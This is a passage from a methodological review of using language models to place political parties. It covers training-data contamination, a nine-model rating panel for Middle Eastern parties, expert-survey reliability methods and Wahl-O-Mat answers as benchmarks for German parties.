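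Recall could already have influenced the summaries, because GPT-4o wrote them after reading the complete manifestos, including the parties' names. If a manifesto contains one vague sentence about cooperation in Europe, a model that associates the party with hostility to the EU might summarise that sentence as "cautious about further integration". The scorer would then give the party a low score with or without its name, and the two scores would agree even though the position came from the party's reputation.

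This worry has some basis, because GPT-4o tended to infer positions that a manifesto didn't state. It may have drawn on the rest of the manifesto, on its training data, or on both. To find out, the team would have to remove party names, leaders' names and slogans from the manifestos before any model summarised them. Corti and Siraj plan to drop the line that identifies each party, but they should also mask the names within sentences, since a manifesto usually mentions its own party.

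Swapping names would be more informative than removing them. A researcher could give a model the same text twice, once under the name of a party known as left-wing and once under that of a party known as right-wing. If the model's score is a weighted average of the text and the reputation, with weight w on the reputation, then:

change in score = w × difference between the two reputations

If the reputations are six points apart and the score moves by 0.6, the reputation has a weight of 0.1. The experiment with human coders and party names used much the same design and would be easy to repeat with language models.

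### The other arguments against leakage

Benoit and colleagues also point to decentralisation, where the models agreed poorly with the experts. They argue that models repeating memorised ratings should have done well on every issue. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but a model may have memorised more about some issues than others. Articles about European parties discuss left and right, immigration and the EU far more often than decentralisation, so both scores and reputations should be easier to recall on those issues. The manifestos also contained favourable statements about decentralisation, which may have outweighed whatever the models had memorised. Neither point shows what the models did with a manifesto that barely mentioned immigration.

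They also argue that the models used a seven-point scale, while the surveys used 11 or 20 points, but converting between scales is easy. A Chapel Hill score of 7.8 out of 10 becomes 1 + 6 × 0.78, or about 5.7, on a scale from 1 to 7. The team itself converted expert scores to use as examples in its prompts. Rounding to a whole number loses some detail but has little effect on a correlation across 235 manifestos.

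The coalition agreements are stronger evidence. No one had published scores for their positions on these six issues, so the models can't have copied them. The models could still have drawn on the reputations of the governing parties.

Finally, the team asked three chatbots about their training data and quoted Gemini's reply that it would not be recalling Chapel Hill scores. The full conversations are less reassuring. Claude replied that it couldn't say with certainty whether it had reliable data on the scores. ChatGPT replied that summaries of the results might have been in its training data, and that it couldn't guarantee it would ignore what it had learned about well-known parties. The team also questioned a newer version of Gemini than the one in the main study.

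A chatbot's answer about whether it has seen a published score is weak evidence, because it has no list of its training documents to consult. It produces a plausible answer from what it has learned about language models in general. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7 about 180 published papers, and the model claimed to recall 14 of them. When researchers then asked for each paper's main effect size, none of the recalled values was within 0.20 of the correct one. The study doesn't measure how often a model denies knowing a value that it can reproduce, which is the more worrying error for a contamination check.

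A model's confidence isn't a good guide either. Di Leo and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 gave its answers an average probability of 99.97%, but its scale was far from a perfect match with the experts.

### Asking for the numbers

A more direct test is to ask the model for the average left-right score a given party received in the 2019 Chapel Hill survey, to one decimal place. A model that estimates the score from the party's reputation will sometimes be exactly right by luck. If its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, it will match the published score about 4% of the time. That is about eight matches in 200 parties, so twenty would be very hard to explain by luck.

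Researchers could also ask a model how many experts rated each party or how much those experts disagreed, since ordinary political writing doesn't include these numbers. A model that fails this test may still have been trained on the scores, because training could move its answers toward them without enabling it to recite them.

Mistakes in a dataset are even better evidence than correct values that a model has seen it. A model that gave the Greek communists their implausibly right-wing manifesto score of +70.59 must have seen the number somewhere. GPT-3.5 put the party far to the left, so at least that placement didn't come from the manifesto entry.

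GPT-3.5's disagreements with the experts also suggest that it wasn't recalling their published scores. The experts put the Movement for Rights and Freedoms, a Bulgarian party, slightly left of centre in 2009, at 4.27 out of 10. Di Leo and colleagues list it as one of GPT-3.5's largest misses, at −4.81 on a scale where zero is roughly the middle. A model with good recall of the Chapel Hill file wouldn't make that mistake. Newer models make fewer such errors, so this evidence may not apply to them.

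Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, developed a more systematic method for psychological questionnaires, and applied it to 21 models and four questionnaires on personality, values and morality. They tested whether a model could:

- reproduce the questions, from their number or with a key word missing
- say which trait each question measures and how to score the answers
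- choose answers that produce a score requested in advance

| Test | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of reproduced questions | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Missing key words recovered | 39% | 79% | No clear baseline |
| Matching questions to traits (F1) | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 for five traits |
| Average error in hitting a requested score | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 to 2.17 |

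Han and colleagues treat success on all these tests as evidence of contamination, which seems too broad. Anyone who understands English can guess that a question about being reserved measures extraversion, and can pick "strongly agree" to get a high score. Only reproducing the questions requires memory, and on that test the average model did no better than a general description of the trait would. GPT-5 clearly did better, so the concern about contamination is justified for some models.

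The method would need changes before anyone used it on party data. A model could know the whole Chapel Hill questionnaire without having seen how experts rated any party. Knowing a scoring rule is a more useful clue if common sense doesn't suggest the rule. For example, 0 is the pro-environment end of the survey's environmental scale. But the main test would still have to use the party scores themselves.

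Invented parties could serve as a control for recall tasks. If a model confidently places a made-up "Nationalist Bloc" on the right, it is using the words in the name. Comparing its answers for real parties with those for invented ones would show how much it knows beyond what the names suggest.

### When the model can search the web

A chatbot that can search the web can find the Chapel Hill file, or an article that quotes it, even if the survey team published the file after the model's training cutoff. Benoit and colleagues avoided the browser versions of their models partly because these increasingly fetch web pages while answering, which makes the results harder to replicate.

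For a voter, a looked-up score with a clear source is a good answer, and probably better than one from memory. But a test that allows search measures whether the model can find and report the right page. Researchers who want to measure recall have to switch search off. If they want to test the product people use, they should record the pages it opened and separately count answers copied from the reference dataset.

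The safest approach is to collect the models' answers before the reference values are public. Bol and Bono came close to this by questioning ChatGPT and their French panel at the same time. A survey team could do this for a whole wave by querying the models while the experts are still filling in their questionnaires.

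## Middle Eastern parties and other gaps in coverage

Researchers can collect a model's answers before a survey only if someone plans to run one. Many parties in the Middle East and North Africa have never published a manifesto or contested a competitive election, and some commit to one position in a founding charter and act on another in office. Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, used nine language models in place of the missing experts. The models agreed closely with one another, but there are hardly any outside ratings to check them against.

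### Nine models as a panel

The corrected version of the dataset, from October 2026, covers 80 parties in 15 countries. The nine models come from eight companies in the United States and China, and include Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen. Each model rated the parties from −10 to +10 on up to 16 scales, in fresh sessions and without seeing documents or the other models' answers. The scales include familiar ones, such as economics and the role of religion in the state, and ones specific to the region, such as pan-Arabism (solidarity among Arab countries) and attitudes to Iran.

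Gara asked the models to rate what a party declares, except that a party that has held power should be scored on its record in office for democracy, civil liberties and press freedom. This is sensible for each party on its own, but it makes parties harder to compare. Two parties with the same promises on press freedom can get very different scores because only one has held power and is scored on its record.

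Some scales don't apply to every party. Pan-Arabism isn't a meaningful scale for a Jewish-Israeli party, so Gara leaves the score blank instead of entering a zero. Zeros would distort regional averages. If four Lebanese parties average +6 on a scale and 16 parties to which it doesn't apply are counted as zeros, the regional average falls to 1.2.

Written definitions of the scales brought the models' ratings closer together. Gemini and Grok first rated parties given only the names of each scale's two end points, then again with full definitions. The average gap between their ratings fell from 2.81 to 2.50 points, and the correlation rose from 0.81 to 0.89. One model had placed Likud, the Israeli right-wing party, at +4 on liberal democracy because it takes part in elections. Once the definition made clear that the use of power also counts, the model moved it to −3. Gara acknowledges that the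 experiment can't show whether the models moved closer to the truth or only closer to his definitions.

### What Krippendorff's alpha measures

Gara's main measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which works with any number of raters and allows for missing ratings. It compares how much raters disagree about the same item with how much any two ratings in the data differ:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

In the version for numerical scales, Dₒ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two ratings. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Here is a small example with invented parties:

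| Party | Model 1 | Model 2 | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | −3 | 9 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 9 |

The squared differences average 6, while all 15 pairs of the six ratings have an average squared difference of 36. Alpha is therefore 1 − 6/36, or 0.83. If the true positions are +6, 0 and −6, both models have the parties in exactly the wrong order, but alpha is still 0.83 because the formula doesn't include the true positions.

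In Gara's data, alpha is 0.86 across 998 combinations of party and scale. A version of alpha that uses only the order of the ratings gives 0.87, so the agreement doesn't depend on how evenly the models spaced their scores.

Some of the agreement between models may come from differences between the scales, however, because Gara calculates one alpha for all of them. If nearly every party in the region supports Palestinian rights and few have a strong commitment to liberal democracy, the models' scores can agree closely even if they reflect only these general patterns. Party membership inflated ChatGPT's correlation across the whole United States Senate in a similar way. A separate alpha for each scale would better measure how much the models agree about individual parties.

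### How many independent opinions are nine models?

Averaging helps most when raters make different mistakes. Suppose that n raters are equally accurate and that the errors of any two correlate at c. Their average is then as accurate as that of this many independent raters:

n / [1 + (n − 1) × c]

If c, the correlation between the models' errors, is 0.5, nine models provide as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8, independent raters. Even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only two. Nobody knows c for Middle Eastern parties, because measuring the models' errors requires knowing the correct answers. It is unlikely to be close to zero, since the models were trained on overlapping text. Gara worries in particular that they all reflect English-language media coverage of the region.

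Gara compared American and Chinese models to look for signs that American media coverage had shaped their ratings. If it had shaped only the American models, the two groups should have disagreed with each other more than models within each group did. This extra disagreement was at most 0.29 points on any scale. Gara rightly draws no strong conclusion from this, because Chinese and American companies may train on many of the same web pages. The models also broadly agreed with Gara's own ratings, but they were following definitions he wrote.

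A small pilot suggests that the models' shared picture of these parties may differ from what the documents contain. Gara compared 117 ratings that Claude based on cited documents with the ones it had given from memory. The two sets correlated at only 0.65 and differed by an average of 3.7 points, with a difference of at least three points in 44% of cases. Reading the documents changed the ratings more than switching models did, since the average gap between one model and the others was only 1.9 to 2.3 points when they rated parties from memory.

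The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 3.7 points come from 117 ratings, which may have been unusually hard cases, while the smaller gaps come from the whole dataset. Random variation between sessions may also explain some of the change, but probably only a small part, since adding definitions and asking again moved Gemini and Grok by only 1.8 points on average. It's also unclear which ratings are better. A charter is good evidence of what a party declares, but an answer from memory may reflect the fact that the party ignores its charter.

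### When models disagree about the question

The widest disagreement in the dataset is about Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that overthrew the Assad government and now rules Syria. On a scale from opposing the regime (−10) to supporting it (+10), three models gave the group −10, two gave it −9, and four gave it between +7 and +8.

The models' written explanations on both sides took into account that the group had taken power, but they differed on which regime the question meant. Some models rated the group's attitude to the Assad government it had overthrown, and the others rated its attitude to the new order it was building. There was a similar split over Ennahda, a Tunisian Islamist party that opposes President Kais Saied's government but defends the constitutional order that followed the 2011 revolution.

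No single number describes such a party well. The mean of the nine scores for Hayat Tahrir al-Sham is about −2, which suggests a mildly critical party and matches neither reading. The median is −9, but it would have been about +7 if one of the five low-scoring models had used the other reading. Gara's dataset gives a range in these cases.

To find out how common the problem is, Gara had three language models classify the reasons for the 22 widest disagreements on this scale. They attributed 64% to interpretation, 18% to conflicting facts and 18% to confusion about the definition. These figures are rough, because the three classifiers agreed in only 76% of their pairwise comparisons and may share the blind spots of the models they were judging. Still, if a question in a knowledge test referred to "the regime" without naming it, some models would be marked wrong for a reasonable reading. Human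 experts could easily disagree in the same way.

The models also disagreed more on most of the scales that deal with the region's own conflicts:

| Scale | Parties rated | Average gap between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Palestinian question | 80 | 1.33 |
| Social freedoms | 80 | 1.82 |
| Economics | 80 | 2.00 |
| Attitude to the regime | 76 | 2.90 |
| Pan-Arabism | 66 | 3.16 |
| Sectarian power-sharing | 11 | 4.03 |

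The last scale measures whether a party wants to keep or abolish quotas for religious communities. The models' scores for Hezbollah spanned 13 or 14 points because some models rated its stated opposition to quotas, while others rated it as a movement of one religious community. The panel is therefore least reliable on the questions where existing datasets help least.

### What the main datasets cover

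*Measuring the Ideology of Political Parties Worldwide* (Lavallée, Marx and colleagues, 2025) combines 18 sources on party positions. The table shows how many countries and parties came from each of the main sources, and the years of the surveys or elections. V-Party is an expert survey from the V-Dem project. The Global Party Survey is a separate expert survey that has run only once.

| Dataset | Countries | Parties | Years |
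|---|---|---|---|
| Chapel Hill, Europe | 39 | 562 | 1999–2024 |
| Chapel Hill, Latin America | 12 | 97 | 2020 |
| Chapel Hill, Israel | 1 | 16 | 2021–2022 |
| Manifesto Project | 66 | 1,319 | Since 1945 |
| V-Party | 166 | 1,790 | 1970–2019 |
| Global Party Survey | 163 | 1,005 | 2019 |

Other counts differ somewhat. Lavallée and colleagues merged parties that had changed their names, and their European count doesn't include the 2024 Chapel Hill wave. The Chapel Hill Expert Survey reports 112 parties for Latin America. Party Facts, an online catalogue that links party datasets, lists 1,391 parties for the Manifesto Project and 3,499 in 178 countries for V-Party. The V-Party figure includes parties for which the dataset has only election results. *Party Organizations Around the Globe*, the paper that introduced V-Party, reports more than 1,900 parties.

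The Chapel Hill team has also surveyed experts in the United States, Canada and Australia. Party Facts counts 760 parties in 52 countries across all the Chapel Hill surveys. But only the European survey has run regularly for 25 years, and the two datasets with the widest coverage stop in 2019. A researcher who wants to test a model on a party founded in 2022 will usually find reference scores only if the party is European.

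The Manifesto Project covers few countries in the Middle East. Princeton University's *Manifesto Project Database* page lists Israel, but not Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Jordan or Lebanon. V-Party and the Global Party Survey cover so many countries that they probably rate some of Gara's parties. He accepts that a few appear in existing datasets and invites other researchers to make the comparison. That would be a good first test of the nine models, and much cheaper than recruiting a new panel. It couldn't resolve cases such as Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, because the expert ratings are from before the group took power.

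Even V-Party does not cover everyone in government. Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, could match only 6,846 of 9,752 members of government from 177 countries to party scores.

### How merged datasets fill the gaps

Lavallée and colleagues' full dataset contains 4,066 parties in 180 countries and almost 1.3 million observations. Many of these observations are filled in from ratings for other years. If experts rated a party in 2002 and 2006, the researchers filled in 2003 to 2005 by drawing a straight line between the two scores. They also extended the first score from each source back five years and the last score forward five years. An expert survey published in 1984 rated 119 parties once but supplies 1,309 observations, because each rating covers 11 years.

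This is reasonable for research on long-term trends, because parties usually move slowly, but it would make a bad answer key for testing whether models know about recent changes. A model that correctly placed a party after a sharp turn in 2022 could lose points if it were graded against an expert score from 2019.

The merged dataset also uses Wikipedia's descriptions of 2,702 parties. It converts labels such as "centre-left" into numbers and, where a page has no such label, estimates a position from the ideologies listed. Lavallée and colleagues find that these scores agree well with expert ratings. But language models also learn from Wikipedia, so a model that matches these scores might only have learned the same labels. This risk is greatest for obscure parties, where the Wikipedia page may be one of the few descriptions available.

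### Missing ratings within a country

Even in a well-covered country, some parties can be poorly covered. In Benoit and Laver's survey, 58 experts answered questions about British parties. Benoit and colleagues report that 54 to 58 of them rated the Conservatives, depending on the issue. For Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, the number ranged from 44 on economic policy to 29 on immigration.

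An expert may leave a rating blank because they think the party has no policy on the issue, or because they don't know whether it has one. Published averages usually don't distinguish these cases, and often don't show how many ratings are missing. If half the experts believe that Plaid Cymru has no immigration policy and the other half give it an average of 8 on a 20-point scale, the dataset lists its position as 8. A model that answered "no clear position" would be marked wrong, even though half the experts agree with that answer.

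The loss of precision is a smaller problem in this case. With the survey's typical standard deviation of 3.3 points, the standard error is about 0.4 for an average of 58 ratings and about 0.6 for an average of 29. But Britain had an unusually large panel. The median party in the survey had 16 raters, and if half of them skipped a question, the standard error would rise from about 0.8 to 1.2. The remaining raters may also differ from those who skipped it, since they probably know the party better or are more willing to guess.

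Gara's instructions, by contrast, required a model that didn't know a party to give its best estimate and report low confidence. Most of the models therefore rated almost every party on almost every applicable scale, so the dataset may look more complete than the models' knowledge is. The published scores are medians that weight guesses and confident answers equally. The confidence ratings might show which parties the models know least about.

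### Does a 6 mean the same everywhere?

Experts usually rate only the parties of their own country. If a Danish party and an American party both get a 6 for economic policy, the two panels may have had different ideas of what a 6 means. To give researchers a common point of comparison, every expert can also rate the same description of an invented party, called an anchoring vignette.

De la Cerda and colleagues used three such parties, one on the left, one in the centre and one on the right. The following invented example shows how the correction works with two panels:

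| Party | Panel in country X | Panel in country Y |
|---|---|---|
| Invented left-wing party | 2 | 3 |
| Invented centrist party | 5 | 4.5 |
| Invented right-wing party | 8 | 6 |
| A real party in the panel's own country | 6 | 6 |

The second panel uses a narrower part of the scale. With country X as the standard, the second panel's rating equals 2 plus half the party's position, so parties at 2, 5 and 8 are rated 3, 4.5 and 6. Reversing the rule converts the panel's rating of 6 to (6 − 2) / 0.5 = 8. The two real parties have the same published score, but the second is as far right as the invented right-wing party, while the first is only slightly right of centre.

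De la Cerda and colleagues estimated these shifts and stretches for each expert separately. The real differences were much smaller than in the example. On a scale where party positions have a standard deviation of 0.81, North American experts placed parties 0.14 too far left on average, and Latin American experts placed them 0.09 too far right. Israeli experts exaggerated the distances between parties by about 17%. Overall, the corrected scores hardly differed from the original averages, but some parties' scores changed noticeably. Comparisons between regions needed more correction than comparisons within them.

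The differences within Europe seem to be small. *Anchoring the Experts* analysed the invented parties in the 2010 Chapel Hill survey and found that experts across Europe put them in a very consistent order. So a test that compares where a model places Swedish and British parties on economics is probably fair.

Vignettes work only if experts understand the descriptions in the same way. Danish experts placed the invented right-wing party further right than other experts did, which de la Cerda and colleagues attribute to Denmark's generous welfare state. But the phrase "opposes high taxes" in the party's description may suggest a different level of taxation in Denmark than in the United States. If so, the experts were imagining different parties, and the correction would adjust for a difference in scale use that didn't exist. Economic positions are also the easiest to describe consistently.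 It would be much harder to write an invented party whose position on religion and the state is clear and means the same in Sweden, Israel and Lebanon.

### How V-Dem combines its experts

V-Dem asks experts to choose between ordered answers, such as how often a government harasses journalists. V-Dem typically has at least five experts for each question, and its 2026 release covers 179 countries. Instead of averaging their answers, it uses a statistical model that allows for strict and lenient experts and gives less weight to unreliable ones. Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Experts Reliable?*, set out the formula for the probability that an expert chooses answer k:

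P(answer k) = Φ(γₖ − β × z) − Φ(γₖ₋₁ − β × z)

Here z is the country's true position, β is the expert's reliability, and the γs are the expert's personal thresholds between one answer and the next. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as in the formula for DW-NOMINATE. Suppose that a country's position is 0.5 and that three invented experts choose between "low", "medium" and "high" press freedom:

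| Expert | Thresholds (γ) | Reliability (β) | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | −1 and 1 | 1 | 7% | 62% | 31% |
| Lenient | −2 and 0 | 1 | 1% | 30% | 69% |
| Very reliable | −3 and 3 | 3 | 0% | 93% | 7% |

The typical expert will probably answer "medium" and the lenient one "high", even though they are rating the same country. Dividing an expert's thresholds by β shows where that expert draws the lines between answers. The very reliable expert draws them at −1 and 1, as the typical expert does, but makes fewer mistakes.

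V-Dem has only the experts' answers, so the software estimates the countries' positions and the experts' thresholds and reliabilities together. If one expert regularly gives higher ratings than others do for the same countries and years, the software treats that expert as lenient. If an expert's ratings have no consistent relationship with the others', the software lowers its estimate of that expert's reliability, and the ratings have less influence on the result. Experts who rate several countries help to link the scales.

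This method measures an expert's reliability by agreement with other experts, so a lone expert who has noticed something the others missed will look unreliable. Marquardt and colleagues were concerned that the model might penalise women in this way, since most V-Dem experts are men. They examined six of the survey's 121 questions and found no consistent difference between men and women.

They did find that confident experts and those who varied their ratings over time tended to be more reliable. Experts who had classed Sweden as undemocratic or North Korea as democratic were less reliable on four of the six questions but slightly more reliable on the other two. The evidence that the model identifies good experts is therefore encouraging but not very strong. According to Marquardt and colleagues, earlier research found that the model generally recovers true positions better than other standard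 methods. De la Cerda and colleagues point out that it doesn't beat the shift-and-stretch method they used.

Either method could easily correct for differences between language models, because all nine of Gara's models rated mostly the same parties. But neither would remove an error that most of the models share, and V-Dem's method could make it worse by treating a model that disagrees as unreliable.

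A model might also apply different standards to different countries. Gara notes that alignment with the West is a basic security strategy for an Israeli party and a disputed ideological choice for an Arab one, so the same score can mean different things. A name swap like the one suggested for manifestos could test for this by presenting the same invented party once as Israeli and once as Lebanese.

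### Do models know less where coverage is thin?

Models are probably less accurate about parties that few people write about, but the direct evidence is limited to results such as Attia and Chudziak's pilot on small Asian parties and GPT-3.5's weaker agreement with experts on Central and Eastern Europe. Gara's results can't show whether models are less accurate in the Middle East, because he has no independent ratings to compare them with.

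Thin coverage also makes the answer key worse, which lowers a model's score even if it knows just as much. The expert panels in the 21-language manifesto study give a rough idea of the size of this effect. If the average of 12 experts has a reliability of 0.90, and random error shrinks with the number of experts in the usual way, the agreement ceiling is:

| Experts per party | Reliability of their average | Agreement ceiling |
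|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

A model with perfect knowledge would therefore correlate at 0.95 with a panel of 12 experts but only at 0.87 with a panel of four, the smallest the Chapel Hill team accepted in its early surveys. Researchers could separate this effect from ignorance by repeatedly drawing four experts at random from a large panel, such as the British one, and scoring the model against them. If the model still correlated much more strongly with these small panels than with small panels elsewhere, it probably knew less about the other countries.

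Manifesto coding has a similar problem outside the countries it was first designed for. In *Manifestos and ideology*, Tarouco, Madeira and Vieira (2022) compared the Manifesto Project's coding of Latin American manifestos with a second coding of the same documents and with other estimates of left-right position. The results differed enough that they called the hand coding's reliability fragile. They recommend having more than one person code each manifesto and measuring how well the coders agree, and they advise users to be cautious about conclusions based on these data.

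Coders misfile statements in well-studied countries too, so the Latin American result doesn't prove that coding is worse in Latin America. But the region has fewer other sources for catching the mistakes. When the Manifesto Project's data put Greek communists on the right, other researchers could see from expert ratings and voter surveys that the placement was wrong. For a small party in Latin America or the Middle East, a wrong score may be the only one available, and a test based on it would count a model's correct answer as an error.

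## German parties' own answers as an alternative reference

Before each German federal election, the parties, including very small ones, answer a common list of questions, and a public agency publishes the replies. Dalerci and colleagues used these replies as the answer key for 39 language models. The two best models matched 67.1% of the parties' answers, while always answering "agree" would have matched 47.5%.

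### How the Wahl-O-Mat works

The answers come from the Wahl-O-Mat, a website that helps voters find the parties closest to their views. The Federal Agency for Civic Education has released a version for every major state, federal and European election since 2002, according to *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025). Users agree, disagree or stay neutral on short statements, and the site ranks the parties by how closely their answers match the user's. *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that people used it more than 21 million times before the 2021 federal election.

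According to tuenews' *Decision-making aid for the Bundestag election*, 29 parties stood nationwide in the 2025 federal election, and all those admitted had answered the 38 statements in advance. For each statement, a party chooses one of the same three answers and writes a short justification.

Dalerci and colleagues used answers from the federal elections of 2013, 2017, 2021 and 2025, excluding statements on which a party had given no position. This left 4,788 answers from 64 parties. Since 4,788 is exactly 126 × 38, the answers probably come from 126 complete questionnaires of 38 statements each, or about 32 parties per election. The test therefore covers many parties but only about 152 different statements.

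### How well the models did

The benchmark tests whether a model can recall party positions. The German prompt, which *MÖVE* prints in full, gives the party's short and long names, the year and the statement, and asks what position the party took. The model may reply only with "agree", "do not agree" or "neutral". Dalerci and colleagues asked each question once and counted only exact matches.

| Model or strategy | Accuracy |
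|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 67.1% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 64.5% |
| GPT-4o | 62.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 61.0% |
| Always "agree" | 47.5% |
| Always "disagree" | 39.7% |
| Random choice among three answers | 33.3% |
| Always "neutral" | 12.8% |

Larger models tended to do better, but GPT-4o Mini tied with DeepSeek R1, which is many times its size, and beat the larger GPT-4o. European models had no advantage on German parties. None of the strongest models of 2026 were tested, so the results don't show how well the best current models would do.

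The small European models had a median accuracy of 31.2%, which is too low for a lack of political knowledge alone to explain. A model with no such knowledge that answered with any mixture of "agree" and "disagree" would score between 39.7% and 47.5%. If it split those answers evenly, it would score 31.2% only by also answering "neutral" about 40% of the time or giving an unusable reply about 28% of the time. Unusable replies are plausible, since some small models often failed to write in German in the benchmark's summarisation test. The scores may therefore reflect the models' ability to follow instructions as much as their political knowledge.

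Neither paper breaks accuracy down by party or by election year, which makes the overall figure hard to interpret. For most voters, the answers of the six best-known parties or alliances (CDU/CSU, SPD, Greens, FDP, Left and AfD) matter far more than the rest. If those six completed all four questionnaires, they would supply 6 × 38 × 4 = 912 answers, only 19% of the total. A model that got 90% of those answers and 62% of the rest right would still score 67.1% overall.

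### How much of the score is guessing?

Suppose that a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the others, with a chance g of guessing correctly. Its accuracy is then:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × g

If the model always guesses "agree", 47.5% of its guesses are right, and an accuracy of 67.1% means that it gets about 37% of the answers right without guessing. If it guesses at random among the three options, a third of its guesses are right, and the share it gets right without guessing is about 51%. The prompt lists "agree" first, so a model that picked the first option whenever it had to guess would benefit, because "agree" is also the most common answer.

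The formula leaves out a common case, in which a model infers a party's answer instead of knowing or guessing it. A model that has learned only that the Greens are an environmentalist party can work out their answers to many statements about climate policy. Such answers show that the model knows the party's reputation, which is still political knowledge, but not that it has learned the party's actual replies.

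Because parties sometimes answer "neutral", a model that never does could score at most 87.2%. For such a model, an accuracy of 67.1% would mean that it chose the party's side on 77% of the statements where the party took one.

The scoring rule also affects which constant answer does best. The Wahl-O-Mat gives a full point for a match and half a point when only one of the two answers is neutral. Under that rule, always answering "neutral" would earn 56.4% on these data, and always answering "agree" would earn 53.9%. Exact matching is stricter and gives "neutral" no more credit than "disagree" when the party's answer is "agree".

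### GermanPartiesQA and the voting chatbots

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *GermanPartiesQA*, used the same kind of answers from one federal and ten state elections between 2021 and 2023. Their dataset has 418 statements and answers from 67 parties, but they tested models only on the parties in the federal parliament. In January 2025, they asked six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere whether a given party answers a statement with "agree", "disagree" or "neutral", and counted exact matches with the party's own answer.

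GPT-4o was the most accurate model and Cohere's older model, Command, was the least accurate. All six models had trouble with the SPD and the CDU/CSU, the main parties of the centre-left and centre-right. This would make sense if models work out answers from ideology, because a party near the centre sides with the left on some statements and the right on others. If accuracy depended mainly on how much people have written about a party, we would expect the models to do better on these two.

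Part of the difficulty may come from the prompt, which, as printed in the paper, includes the party and the statement but not the election or the year. A party's state branches answer their own questionnaires, so the right answer for the SPD in Berlin may be wrong for the SPD in Saxony-Anhalt. The benchmark by Dalerci and colleagues avoids most of this problem by using only federal elections and naming the year.

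Batzner and colleagues compare the models with random answers and with always answering "neutral". Both baselines are easy to beat. Always answering "agree" would be a harder one, and it should be calculated separately for each party. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) uses Wahl-O-Mat answers from 2021 to 2025 as training data. About 53% of the CDU/CSU's 676 answers in that data are "agree", so a model that scored 50% on the CDU/CSU would beat both baselines but do worse than always answering "agree".

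Giving models the manifestos doesn't remove the mismatch. Before the 2025 election, a team at TU Dortmund University tested two chatbots that search party documents before answering. The team reports that wahl.chat's answers deviated from the parties' Wahl-O-Mat positions in one case in four, and wahlweise.info's in one in two. Some of these deviations may not be chatbot errors, because a manifesto doesn't always address a statement that the party had to answer.

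### What a recorded answer gains

The parties' own answers can serve directly as the answer key, without averaging specialists' opinions, sorting sentences into categories or fitting a model of voting. If the SPD answered "agree", then "agree" is the correct answer to the question of what the SPD replied. The key therefore contains almost no random error, and a model with perfect knowledge could score 100%. With expert ratings, disagreement within the panel keeps even a perfect model below 100%.

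The model also gets the same question the party got. This avoids mismatches like the one over "Economic Goals" in Japan and South Korea, although a model can still misread the statement.

The parties' answers also cover Germany very well, including dozens of parties that hold no seats. An expert panel would struggle to rate these parties, and they have no parliamentary votes to scale. Because each party gives its own answers, researchers don't have to decide whether its leaders, its manifesto or its members of parliament best represent it.

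There are small exceptions, because parties sometimes amend their answers. Batzner and colleagues keep only the latest version for each election, so a model that had learned the original answer would be marked wrong.

### What the answers leave out

The statements aren't a representative sample of political issues. Batzner and colleagues write that experts typically choose the topics for such tools in a participatory process. Because the tools are meant to tell parties apart, their editors have good reason to prefer statements on which the parties disagree. This makes the test harder than a random selection of policy questions would be. The list also changes with every election, so accuracy could fall from 2021 to 2025 only because the later statements were harder.

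Parties also know that the tool will compare their answers with those of millions of voters. Suppose that 60% of users agree with a statement, 30% disagree and 10% are neutral. Under the Wahl-O-Mat's scoring rule, the party's average match on that statement depends on its answer:

| Party's answer | Calculation | Average match |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Neutral | 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.90 | 0.55 |
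| Disagree | 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10 | 0.35 |

A party that privately disagrees could gain 0.20 by answering "neutral" and 0.30 by answering "agree". This incentive is small, since changing one answer out of 38 would raise the party's overall match by less than one percentage point. The party also has to justify its answer in public, and its supporters may notice if the answer contradicts the manifesto. The answers alone can't show how often parties answer strategically. A strategic answer is still correct for the benchmark, but it would mislead a researcher who wants to know what the party would do in office.

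The three options don't show how far a party would go. One party may want slightly fewer asylum seekers and another almost none, yet both would answer "disagree" to a statement that their state should accept more. "Neutral" is even less clear, because it can mean that a party is divided, has no policy or supports the idea under certain conditions. In a 2024 version of their paper, Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that standardised answers may lack the context of longer ones.

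Offering two options instead of three would make matters worse. TU Dortmund's *Analyse von KI-Wahlhilfen* (2025) shows two of the prompts from the chatbot test, both about continued military support for Ukraine. One asks whether each party is neutral, in favour or opposed, and the other asks only whether it agrees. A chatbot that followed the second wording strictly could not give a correct answer for a neutral party.

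### An answer key that everyone can read

The Wahl-O-Mat exists to publicise the parties' answers, so a researcher can't keep them secret. Its edition for the 2026 state election in Saxony-Anhalt passed 500,000 uses a week after its launch, according to the federal agency bpb's press release *Wahl-O-Mat zur Landtagswahl in Sachsen-Anhalt erreicht halbe Million Nutzungen* (2026). Batzner and colleagues have also posted their dataset online, with the statements in German and English and each party's answer and justification. A model can easily learn from this plain text, and *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* shows that researchers already train models on such answers deliberately.

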